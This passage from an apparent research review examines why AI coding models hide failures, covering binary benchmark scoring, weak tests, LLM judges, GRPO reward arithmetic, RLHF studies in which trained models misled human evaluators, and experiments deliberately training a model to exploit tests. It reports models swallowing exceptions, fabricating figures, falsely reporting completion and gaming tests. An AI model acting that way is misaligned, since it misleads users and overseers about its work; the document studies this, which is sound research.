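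They examined ten influential benchmarks to see how common this scoring is. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a code change counts only if it passes the unit tests. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Only SWE-bench is devoted to software, so the survey is better evidence about language models in general than about coding models.

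Benchmarks also tend to leave out tasks on which stopping would be right. Every task in SpecBench, the set of 30 large programming tasks from Zhao and colleagues, comes with a reference program that passes all the tests. This is a sensible way to exclude broken tasks, but it means an agent that stops has always failed. Users' requests aren't guaranteed to have a solution. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that some real-world questions are inherently unanswerable, and that a model can avoid errors on them by abstaining.

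### A penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, stopping earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the test's designer chooses. An attempt is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels, leaving p > t. The designer can therefore set the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is worthwhile.

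| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Value of an attempt with a 10% chance | With an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

An attempt at a coding task with a 10% chance of passing is worth 0.1 points under pass/fail scoring. With t at 0.75, a failure loses 3 points, so the attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 and the model should stop. The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make an attempt worthwhile at any chance above 67%. The penalty of 3 also reverses the ranking of the two models above, because the one that stops keeps its 60 points and the one that guesses falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

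Exams for people have long used such penalties, including India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, and formerly the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, and that developers of established benchmarks such as SWE-bench should adopt the rule, since a new honesty benchmark is easy to ignore. The 2026 Nature version of the paper calls this open-rubric evaluation.

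Stating the rule matters because no single level of caution suits every penalty. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty is high. If the prompt states the threshold, the same model can score well whatever its value by adjusting how often it stops. An auditor can also run the same tasks at several thresholds and compare the model's accuracy and error rate at each. Kalai and colleagues call the desired result behavioural calibration, meaning the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise stops. They leave open whether existing models can do this.

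The proposal has a gap when applied to code, which its inventors partly acknowledge. They say that the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, and that their analysis ignores how serious an error is. A program that crashes with a clear message would therefore lose the same 3 points as one that returns wrong figures without warning, although the crash is much easier for the user to deal with. A benchmark would also need to recognise when a program stops to report a problem honestly, because an automatic test that expects a table and receives a `ValueError` records only a failure.

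### Tests that check too little

Pass/fail scoring rewards hiding a failure only if the tests might miss it. With thorough tests, a hidden failure and a crash both score 0. But if the tests have a chance q of missing the hidden failure, its expected score rises to q, while a crash or an honest stop still scores 0.

Weak tests also undermine the penalty in an open rubric, because a model gains by passing the tests whether or not its program is right. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of doing what the user wanted and an 80% chance of passing. With t at 0.75, submitting it earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that maximised its score would submit the program even though it is probably wrong.

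SpecBench illustrates how much visible tests can miss. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and held-out tests, depending on how the surrounding search program chose which versions to develop further. Zhao and colleagues plot the averages for other models but don't give the numbers. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap. Visible scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones.

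An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, does give figures for each model, though on different tasks. Agents spent 100 steps improving either code for graphics processors or solutions to problems such as scheduling and packing. They could see a public score but not the researchers' private one. The table shows how often the public score improved but the private one did not.

| Model | Graphics code (43 tasks) | Scheduling, packing and similar (10 tasks) |
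|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These rates probably overstate the problem. For graphics code, the private score measured how fast a whole model trained, and the function being improved may take up little of that time. If a faster function made no difference to total training time, random variation alone would put about half the results at or below the original speed, and each would count against the agent. The tasks also test speed and solution quality more than errors, so they provide little evidence about hidden failures.

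SpecBench's gap also needs careful interpretation, because it can reflect a lack of ability. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a measure of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. But the most common problem was less devious. Agents wrote features that worked alone but failed when combined. On the SQL database task, for example, they wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. A query that needed all three failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. An agent that couldn't design a better database would produce the same gap as one that saw no need to. On several tasks, adding visible tests that combined features hardly changed the gap, which suggests that those agents lacked the ability.

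The closest example to a hidden failure is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed all of the well-known suite of more than 900 C programs that its developers relied on. That suite checks whether valid programs produce the right output, but not whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's tests on the compiler, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones.

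Nearly all of the compiler's roughly 50 held-out failures involved invalid programs that it compiled instead of reporting an error. It accepted a call that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters, and a program that declared the same variable twice. The 83.3% pass rate overstates how well it did on new tests, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the suite that the developers had used. It passed about two-thirds of the rest. Nobody built a second version of the compiler with tests for invalid programs, so the cause is not certain, but the failures are concentrated in the part of the job that the suite left out.

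### Judges that accept broken code

Tests take time to write and run, so some evaluations use a judge, a language model that reads a program and decides whether it is correct. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) found that a judge-based score can stay high even when most of the programs can't run. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 short Python problems with a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and two versions of it that were trained further, one with rewards from running tests and the other with rewards from a judge.

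About 0.4% of the original model's answers were invalid Python in both evaluations. For the version trained with a judge, the share rose from 0.42% in the first evaluation to 66.90% in the second, nearly always because of a mismatched closing bracket. This version's score from the judge, a larger Qwen model, fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%.

Much of that stability comes from the measure, Pass@32, which is the estimated chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. If the judge approved each attempt independently with a probability of only 10%, the score would still be 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. The judge was more informative about single attempts, where it scored the damaged version 16 points below the original model, compared with a 22-point difference when the tests were run.

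| Second evaluation, at least one success in 128 attempts | Original model | Version trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| Judge approves and the code is valid Python | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| Code passes the tests | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The judge also approved 61% of the damaged version's invalid answers, compared with 83% of its valid ones, so more than half of the answers it approved could not run. Checking whether Python can parse the code would have caught all of these invalid answers, and Fetanat recommends reporting the result of that check next to any judge's score.

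The study doesn't show that training caused the damage, because the original files and settings are incomplete and a fault in loading the trained versions could also explain it. The result shows that a judge can reward code for looking right, but not that judges prefer hidden failures to crashes, because invalid Python is a visible failure. The trading-software benchmark showed that judges can miss silent failures too.

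### Tests that reject correct code

A benchmark can also be too strict. MBPP, which supplied 257 of Fetanat's problems, doesn't give the model the function name that its tests use, so a correct function with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38% on these problems. The test results in the table are therefore too low, but the comparison between the two models is still useful because neither was given the names.

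OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve and reported that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

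Tests that reject good solutions change what the last few points on a leaderboard measure, though they don't directly favour hidden failures. Once a model can solve nearly all the sound problems, it can raise its score only by meeting a faulty test's arbitrary requirements, which is easier if it remembers the original solution. A developer who pursued those points would be training the model to satisfy tests at the expense of the user's request. It isn't known whether any developer has done this.

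### How a benchmark can shape a model

The explanation still has to show how benchmark scoring affects a model's behaviour, because developers normally try to keep benchmark problems out of training. Kalai and colleagues prove that binary scoring rewards guessing and document that influential benchmarks use it. They also say that developers optimise models to be good test-takers, but they don't explain how. Scoring could affect models in at least three ways.

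The simplest way benchmark scoring could encourage guessing is through the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. If developers release the checkpoint with the best benchmark scores, they will tend to choose one that guesses more. This effect is probably small. Suppose the share of tasks on which a checkpoint stops instead of guessing has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of −0.5 with the benchmark score. The best of ten checkpoints scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so choosing it lowers the rate of stopping by about 1.5 points. The effect could add up over several generations of models, but one round could not turn a model that usually reports a missing column into one that never does.

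SpecBench documents this kind of selection among programs, but not among models. The search program that picked a table of memorised answers over a real compiler was selecting by visible score. Zhao and colleagues also compared search strategies, including one that always kept the best-scoring version so far. Codex had its largest gap under that strategy, but OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, did not, so selecting by score doesn't always widen the gap.

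Benchmark scores could also influence a model through the choice of its training data. A developer can train small models on different mixtures of text and code and keep the mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Examples of programmers stopping to explain a problem would not raise a pass/fail score, so the developer might replace them with more solved exercises. This is an inference from how the scores work, and no direct evidence shows that it has happened.

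The third route, through training tasks, could have the largest effect. A developer who wants a better SWE-bench score can collect thousands of similar problems with tests and reward the model for passing them. The reward would then apply the benchmark's scoring rule at every step of training. Evaluation and training can be so close that they share code. In Fetanat's study, the same program extracted code from the model's answers for both scoring and the test-based reward. This overlap is documented for one small research model. Little is known about how much developers of commercial models design training tasks around particular benchmarks.

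If this third route is the main one, benchmark scoring and training rewards are two parts of the same explanation. The reward changes the model, and the benchmark is part of the reason the developer chose that reward. Mohsin and colleagues claim a broader connection and list binary grading as a cause of reward hacking in training on human preferences. But people who compare two answers don't use a benchmark's grades, so the claim needs another step, such as a developer choosing the reward model that leads to the best benchmark scores.

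### Customers and differences between models

Developers face pressure from customers as well as from benchmark scores. A company that sells a coding model has good reason to care about hidden failures, because a customer whose accounts are wrong as a result may cancel or complain publicly. The company can use these complaints to write private tests that give a model credit for stopping instead of hiding a failure. Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is valuable, and developers could learn the same from their customers.

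A benchmark can score a model soon after it is ready to test, while a customer may take months to notice a false figure and may never trace it to the model. Customers also choose a product before they know how often it hides failures, and a published ranking is one of the few ways they can compare products. Customer pressure should therefore do more to reduce failures that people discover quickly than those that are well hidden.

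Differences between models are harder to explain this way. Claude Opus reported missing facts far more often than Claude Haiku did, although both come from the same company and compete on much the same public benchmarks. Pass/fail scoring gives both models the same credit for stopping, so something else must have made Opus stop, whether later training, greater ability or private tests.

The timing also weakens this explanation. Since 2021, HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, has counted only programs that pass its tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 two years later, yet GPT-4 mostly reported Twiss's missing column. Benchmark scoring can explain why GPT-5 covered it up only if OpenAI optimised GPT-5 more heavily than GPT-4 for such scores, or for tasks like those in the benchmarks, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

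## The case for training rewards

A training reward changes a model at every training step, whereas a benchmark affects it only through its developer's choices. If a program that hides a failure earns a higher reward than one that stops and reports it, training makes hidden failures more common, even if the developer didn't intend that. In the approval version of this explanation, people reward code because it looks finished. In the test version, code earns its reward by passing automatic tests that never trigger the fault.

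### The reward-shaped failure hypothesis

In *AIRA*, Parris calls the approval version the reward-shaped failure hypothesis. He reasons that people who rate programs penalise crashes heavily and wrong or degraded results much less. Training on their ratings would push a model towards code that appears correct under the conditions raters are likely to check. A script that swallows an exception and finishes in a simple sandbox could then outscore one that reports the error.

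This is conjecture, since Parris presents no ratings showing that people judge code this way. He lists a controlled comparison between a base model and one trained on human feedback as future work.

The formula for reward models does at least show how careless the raters would have to be. Suppose they compare a hidden failure with an honest stop on the same impossible task. A share d of them notice the hidden failure and choose the honest stop, and the rest choose the program that seems to work. A reward model that fits these choices scores the hidden failure higher by

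score gap = ln((1 − d) / d)

This is positive whenever fewer than half the raters notice. If 20% notice, the gap is 1.39 points.

Even a small gap in score can greatly increase how often a model hides failures. Developers usually train a model to maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is the standard one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) with weight β, the best solution multiplies the starting odds of a hidden failure over an honest stop by e^(gap/β). Suppose 40% of raters notice the hidden failure and β is 0.1. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, so a model that began with even odds would hide the failure 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but a mild preference among raters could in principle produce behaviour as uniform as GPT-5's ten row-number answers.

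### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model against human preferences. This is the best-known experiment on approval, but it is now two years old and used small models.

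For the programming half of the study, Wen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to imitate correct solutions to programming-contest problems, and then trained it with rewards. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

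Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. The share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model's training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. The students weren't making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

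Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of a student's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions. They had fewer of the fragile lines students looked for, such as one that might read past the end of a list. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

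The study is less conclusive about hidden failures. Its programs mostly gave wrong answers without suppressing any error, which is closer to an ordinary bug. The statistical evidence is also weak. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the later programs, but the p-value for the increase was 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### The reply to Wen and colleagues

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the other half of the study, in which a model had to answer questions about a story and argue for its answers. The reward models never received the story, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The training code also cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. As a result, the model could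 learn almost nothing except how to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran one version of this experiment with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They then shortened the stories again, keeping the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased, so the original result also depended on the model or prompt. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions it.

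The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has rerun the training. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could encourage dense code, which might explain why the programs became harder to read.

But Wen and colleagues also trained models using the full measure of correctness as the reward, which for programs meant passing every test. Correctness then improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. If the programming runs had the same length limits, the weaker reward can explain this difference but the limits can't. The result is therefore moderate evidence that a weak reward makes faults harder for people to find. This evidence applies more to rewards based on tests than to rewards based on human approval, because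 no person scored a program during training.

### When users accept code

Twiss's explanation, also conjecture, concerns approval from users rather than from hired raters. When an assistant suggests code, the user accepts or rejects it, and the developer can record that choice and train on it. Twiss suspects that users kept accepting code that ran, so models learned to produce it.

Acceptance is a poor signal because users give it before they discover most hidden failures. If they notice a fifth of hidden failures before accepting, the other four-fifths count as successes. If the model instead stops and admits it couldn't finish, users have nothing to accept, so the attempt counts as a failure or isn't counted at all. A developer could instead record whether the code is still in the project a month later. That would catch failures that users find within the month, but a wrong figure that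 nobody notices would still count as a success.

Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, though they don't say whether any of those systems wrote code. They say their doubts are about feedback from hired annotators.

### Tests as the reward

Approval may matter less for code than for conversation. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) reports that developers generally avoid reward models when training a model to code, and instead run its programs and reward the results. The programs mostly have to pass tests, which may not teach the model anything about how to handle an error.

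Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, made the best-known complaint about this kind of training. He wrote that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case", and called for better rewards when exceptions occur. His example, an absurdly cautious function for dividing one number by another, was partly a joke. Excessive caution doesn't always hide failures, because an unnecessary check can still raise a clear error. One person who replied described a more harmful habit of inserting fake values so that a function can never fail. Karpathy blamed reinforcement learning but said he didn't know what the laboratories were doing, so his post is evidence of how the models' behaviour seemed to an experienced user, but not of its cause.

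### Eight attempts at one task

A small calculation shows how tests could produce this behaviour. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the developer compares each attempt's reward with the others':

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

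Suppose the task is to fix the missing-column program and the only test checks that the script runs to the end and saves a table. In eight attempts, two swallow the exception and pass. The other six fail because they crash, raise a clear error or tell the user that the column is missing. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt that swallows the exception gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, including any that reported the problem clearly.

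The imbalance changes as the habit spreads. If a share p of the attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When seven of the eight attempts swallow the exception, their advantage shrinks to +0.38, while the one that stops honestly gets −2.65. When all eight swallow it, every advantage is zero and this task no longer affects training. By then the model rarely stops honestly, so even a better reward would have few honest stops to reinforce.

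A strict test removes the advantage. The table compares the impossible task above with a solvable one. On the solvable task, two attempts are correct, two hide a failure, and four stop or crash.

| Task and test | Correct program | Hidden failure | Honest stop or crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, weak test | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Impossible, strict test | none | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, weak test | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
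| Solvable, strict test | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the test is strict, no attempt at the impossible task passes, so the model learns nothing from it. On the solvable task, the hidden failure loses its advantage, but an honest stop still scores no better than a crash. To favour the honest stop, the developer needs a test that rewards it, such as one that runs the program on a file without the column and passes only if the program raises a clear error. If three of the eight attempts do so, those three each get +1.29 and the attempts that swallow the exception each get −0.77.

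Training can reinforce hiding failures only if the model sometimes hides them already, which is likely because human code often does the same. If the model's attempts swallowed the exception as often as Java programmers on GitHub leave a handler empty (12.4%), 65% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one that did so and could be rewarded for passing a weak test. The model would learn the habit from its training data, and the reward would then raise its frequency above the human rate, which is hard to explain by imitation alone.

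### Why weak tests are likely

Programmers write few tests for exceptions, so tests collected from public repositories will mostly cover cases where everything works. Paul and colleagues add that tests usually supply well-formed inputs, so they can miss programs that break the rules other code relies on.

Developers can also have language models write the tests. According to Paul and colleagues, the usual methods rely on circular agreement between generated outputs and often produce brittle or wrong tests. Such tests could even require programs to hide failures. If most of the generated programs return 0 when a value is missing, a test based on their agreement will require 0, and a program that raises an error will fail.

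These gaps matter more on hard tasks. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods such as GRPO need rewards to differ between attempts, and that on difficult problems almost every attempt may score zero. Suppose 1% of attempts at a hard task are correct and 5% hide a failure well enough to pass. A group of eight attempts then has about an 8% chance of including a correct program and about a 34% chance of including a hidden failure that passes, so the model would learn mostly from the hidden failures.

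Retries have a similar effect within a single attempt. Suppose an agent can rerun the tests, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of passing them by hiding the failure. An agent that admits failure after the first failed test scores zero, but one that makes 20 rewrites has a 64% chance of passing. Rewarding the result reinforces the persistence as well as the final program. Developers can't simply discourage persistence, because solvable tasks often require it.

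### Partial credit for running

Partial credit can reward a hidden failure even when the tests are strict. Developers use it because a pass/fail reward gives a nearly correct program the same score as nonsense. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a program that computes the right answer but never prints it. Its scheme gives 0.2 for code that Python can parse, 0.4 for code that also runs without an error and 0.6 for code that also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed.

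The next table applies these rewards to eight attempts at the missing-column task, none of which passes a test. The last column uses the GRPO formula. Sijwali and Saha trained with a different method, but their rewards would rank the attempts in the same order.

| Response | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says in words that the column is missing | 1 | 0.0 | −1.64 |
| Raises a clear error | 3 | 0.2 | −0.63 |
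| Swallows the exception and prints nothing | 2 | 0.4 | +0.38 |
| Prints made-up figures | 2 | 0.6 | +1.39 |

The scheme gives the lowest score to raising an error, the standard way for a program to report that it can't continue, and the highest score to inventing figures. It doesn't penalise every honest way of stopping, because a program that prints "column missing" and then ends normally would also earn 0.6.

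This is a property of the scoring rule, and Sijwali and Saha's small pilot can't show whether it matters in practice. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested each version on 20 problems. The best version produced valid Python 60% of the time, up from 45%, but passed at least one test on only one of the 20 problems. They didn't count hidden failures or compare partial credit with a pass/fail reward.

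Ouyang and colleagues compared rewards using diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several passes. One of these models, DiffuCoder, solved 14.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a difficult benchmark, after training with a test-based reward. It solved 7.3% when they rewarded it only for valid syntax, a superficial sign of quality.

A reward that skips the tests can still work well. Ouyang and colleagues also trained DiffuCoder using scores from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code without running it. The model then solved 15.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems and 67.1% of an easier set, compared with 53.9% of the easier set when trained with the test-based reward. Pylint also warns about handlers that catch every kind of exception, so its scores could discourage some swallowed errors. It would not flag `except KeyError: pass`, which names the exception before discarding it.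 The study didn't measure hidden failures, so it is better evidence for the general claim that the choice of reward matters than for any claim about concealment.

### Rewards with several criteria

A reward could also include qualities that tests don't measure. Paul and colleagues collected more than 350,000 pairs of programs in which one is better than the other, and used them to train reward models that score code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. They found that existing reward models had limited ability to score anything except correctness.

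None of the five criteria covers whether a program reports its own failures. A reviewer might mark down an empty exception handler for poor maintainability, but shorter code with no error messages can also look cleaner. A developer who wanted the reward to cover hidden failures would probably need a separate criterion, with pairs in which the better program stops with a clear error and the worse one keeps running.

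### Training a model to exploit its tests

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that deliberately reward bad behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on coding tasks that an agent could pass without doing the work properly. They then tested it on different tasks, whose tests contradicted the instructions. A program could pass these impossible tasks only by cheating or by treating the tested cases specially, so the right response was to stop and honestly say why.

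The share of attempts that exploited the tests rose from 3% to 38% on tasks adapted from LiveCodeBench, but only slightly on tasks adapted from SWE-bench. The model's pretraining and its token-by-token generation stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. The experiment counted exploited tests, not swallowed exceptions, but a program that passes a test by exploiting it also looks finished without doing what was asked.

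Khursheed and colleagues first taught some versions of the model a written constitution that included rules to be honest and never to game an evaluation, but these versions still learned to exploit the coding tests. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution, in about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the cheating on code, though those rewards came from single questions in conversation. On short text tasks whose prompts revealed a flawed grading rule, however, the same versions cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training.

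Khursheed and colleagues found a similar split when they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering them in their original form. Within 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests that it hadn't seen in training rose from 8% to 82%, while its answers to ordinary requests barely changed. A coding model that stops and admits it can't finish is also declining a task. If this behaviour responds to rewards in the same way, training could remove it from coding work but not from conversation, so a chatbot's willingness to say "I don't know" would be weak evidence of how it handles a missing column when writing code.

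These results don't show how much commercial training has this effect. Khursheed and colleagues studied one model at one size and trained only a small set of added parameters. They call their setup deliberately artificial, since every coding task in the reward-hacking run could be exploited. Perhaps only a few tasks in a commercial training mixture have that flaw, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportion. Developers can also create such tasks by accident. Khursheed and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* as a case of training that inadvertently rewarded exploits.

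### Faults that raters miss and faults that tests miss

Training on raters' approval rewards a model for hiding faults that raters don't inspect, while training on test results rewards it for hiding faults that the tests don't cover, which can be different faults.

| Kind of hidden failure | Reward from people's approval | Reward from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exception | Succeeds if raters run the code without reading it | Succeeds if tests check only that the program finishes |
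| Fabricated data | Succeeds if the values look plausible | Succeeds if tests check only the format |
| Stub presented as finished | Succeeds if raters never use the feature | Fails if a test calls the function and checks its result |
| False report of completion | Succeeds if raters trust the summary | Makes no difference |

The last row shows the clearest contrast. Ordinary tests don't check what an agent says about its work, so a purely test-based reward doesn't directly reward it for claiming that it checked the values. If false reports became more common during training, approval would be a more likely cause. Readability could also distinguish the two. People who read code tend to prefer tidy programs, but ordinary tests don't measure tidiness, and the programs in Wen and colleagues' test-based experiment became harder to read.

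The timing fits training on tests better than training on human approval. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4, which mostly reported Twiss's missing column, so approval could explain GPT-5's behaviour only if that feedback had changed. Training on automatically checked answers became prominent later, with reasoning models. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways, and a rater who only wanted the error to disappear would have approved GPT-5's row numbers as readily as a weak test would have passed them.

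### The unpublished rewards

The companies publish little about their rewards, which weakens both versions of the explanation. Outsiders rarely know which tests a company used, whether it gave partial credit for code that ran, or how it scored a model that stopped and reported the failure. Supporters of the explanation can therefore adjust it too easily, citing weak tests when a model hides a failure and strict tests when it stops honestly. A difference in rewards could explain why Claude Opus reported missing facts more often than Claude Haiku, but so could a difference in ability.

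A developer could make the explanation testable without releasing its training data. It could publish the share of coding tasks on which an honest stop earns a higher reward than a crash, and the share of training tests that trigger an error and check how the program responds. If both shares were high for a model that still hid failures, the test version of the explanation would be hard to defend.

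## Whether better-calibrated rewards change the behaviour

If badly set rewards teach models to hide failures, correcting the rewards should make hidden failures rarer. Researchers have tried several corrections, usually called "calibration", which can mean two things. Reward calibration is how well the rewards for different outcomes match what those outcomes are worth to the user. Sijwali and Saha's partial-credit scheme, which gives 0.6 for printing made-up figures and 0.2 for raising a clear error, is badly calibrated in this sense. Confidence calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

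A developer can correct a model's stated confidence without stopping it from hiding failures in its code. For example, a model could learn to state 20% confidence in its made-up figures and still receive more reward for them than for an error. Most published fixes target stated confidence, so their effect on hidden failures depends on whether better calibration also changes the code the model writes.

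### Measuring calibration in code models

The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of them, and 40 of those (80%) work, a gap of 10 points. It assigns 40% confidence to the other 50, and 10 of those (20%) work, a gap of 20 points. Each group contains half the programs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

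A model can have a perfect ECE of zero without helping the user tell good programs from bad ones. Half of these programs work, so a model that stated 50% every time would score zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this weakness. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), shows the difference between the two models. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.185 while the constant 50% scores 0.25.

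In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) measured how well calibrated GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 were when completing lines, writing functions and repairing bugs. When they used token probabilities as the measure of confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Only 52% of completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. When they asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence, its ECE ranged from 0.17 on short functions to 0.60 on one set of bug repairs.

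ECE needs a second measure beside it, as some of their lowest figures show. When they asked Codex whether its code was right on another set of repairs, its ECE was only 0.02, but its Brier score was just 3% better than that of a constant guess. Adjusting the confidence figures with known results cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but the adjustment didn't transfer well between tasks. On writing functions, an adjustment fitted to line completion gave an ECE of 0.54, compared with 0.08 for one fitted to writing functions.

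Those models are long out of date, and newer figures are patchy. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) asked models how likely their code was to be secure. ECE was about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of it from overconfidence. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports values from 0.07 to 0.28 for several open models. On general questions, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most accurate of 15 frontier models was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice that of someone who guesses at random and knows the odds of being right. Poor calibration clearly persists beyond the 2024 models, but none of these figures measures how well today's strongest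 coding models predict whether their code will work.

Even that measurement would depend on the tests. Suppose 95 of 100 programs pass a weak test and 30 of those hide a failure. If the model's stated confidence is 95% for every program, it is perfectly calibrated against the test, although only 65 of the programs do what the user wanted.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced some overconfidence to reward models trained on human preferences. They took pairs of better and worse answers and added random confidence scores. When they compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a score of 7 to 10 than to the one with 0 to 3, even if the answer was bad. Training against such a reward model teaches a language model to claim high confidence whether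 or not its answer is right.

Their first fix, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. They make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer in a pair, then train the reward model to prefer the confident copy of the better answer and the unconfident copy of the worse one. They then train the language model with it in the usual way.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

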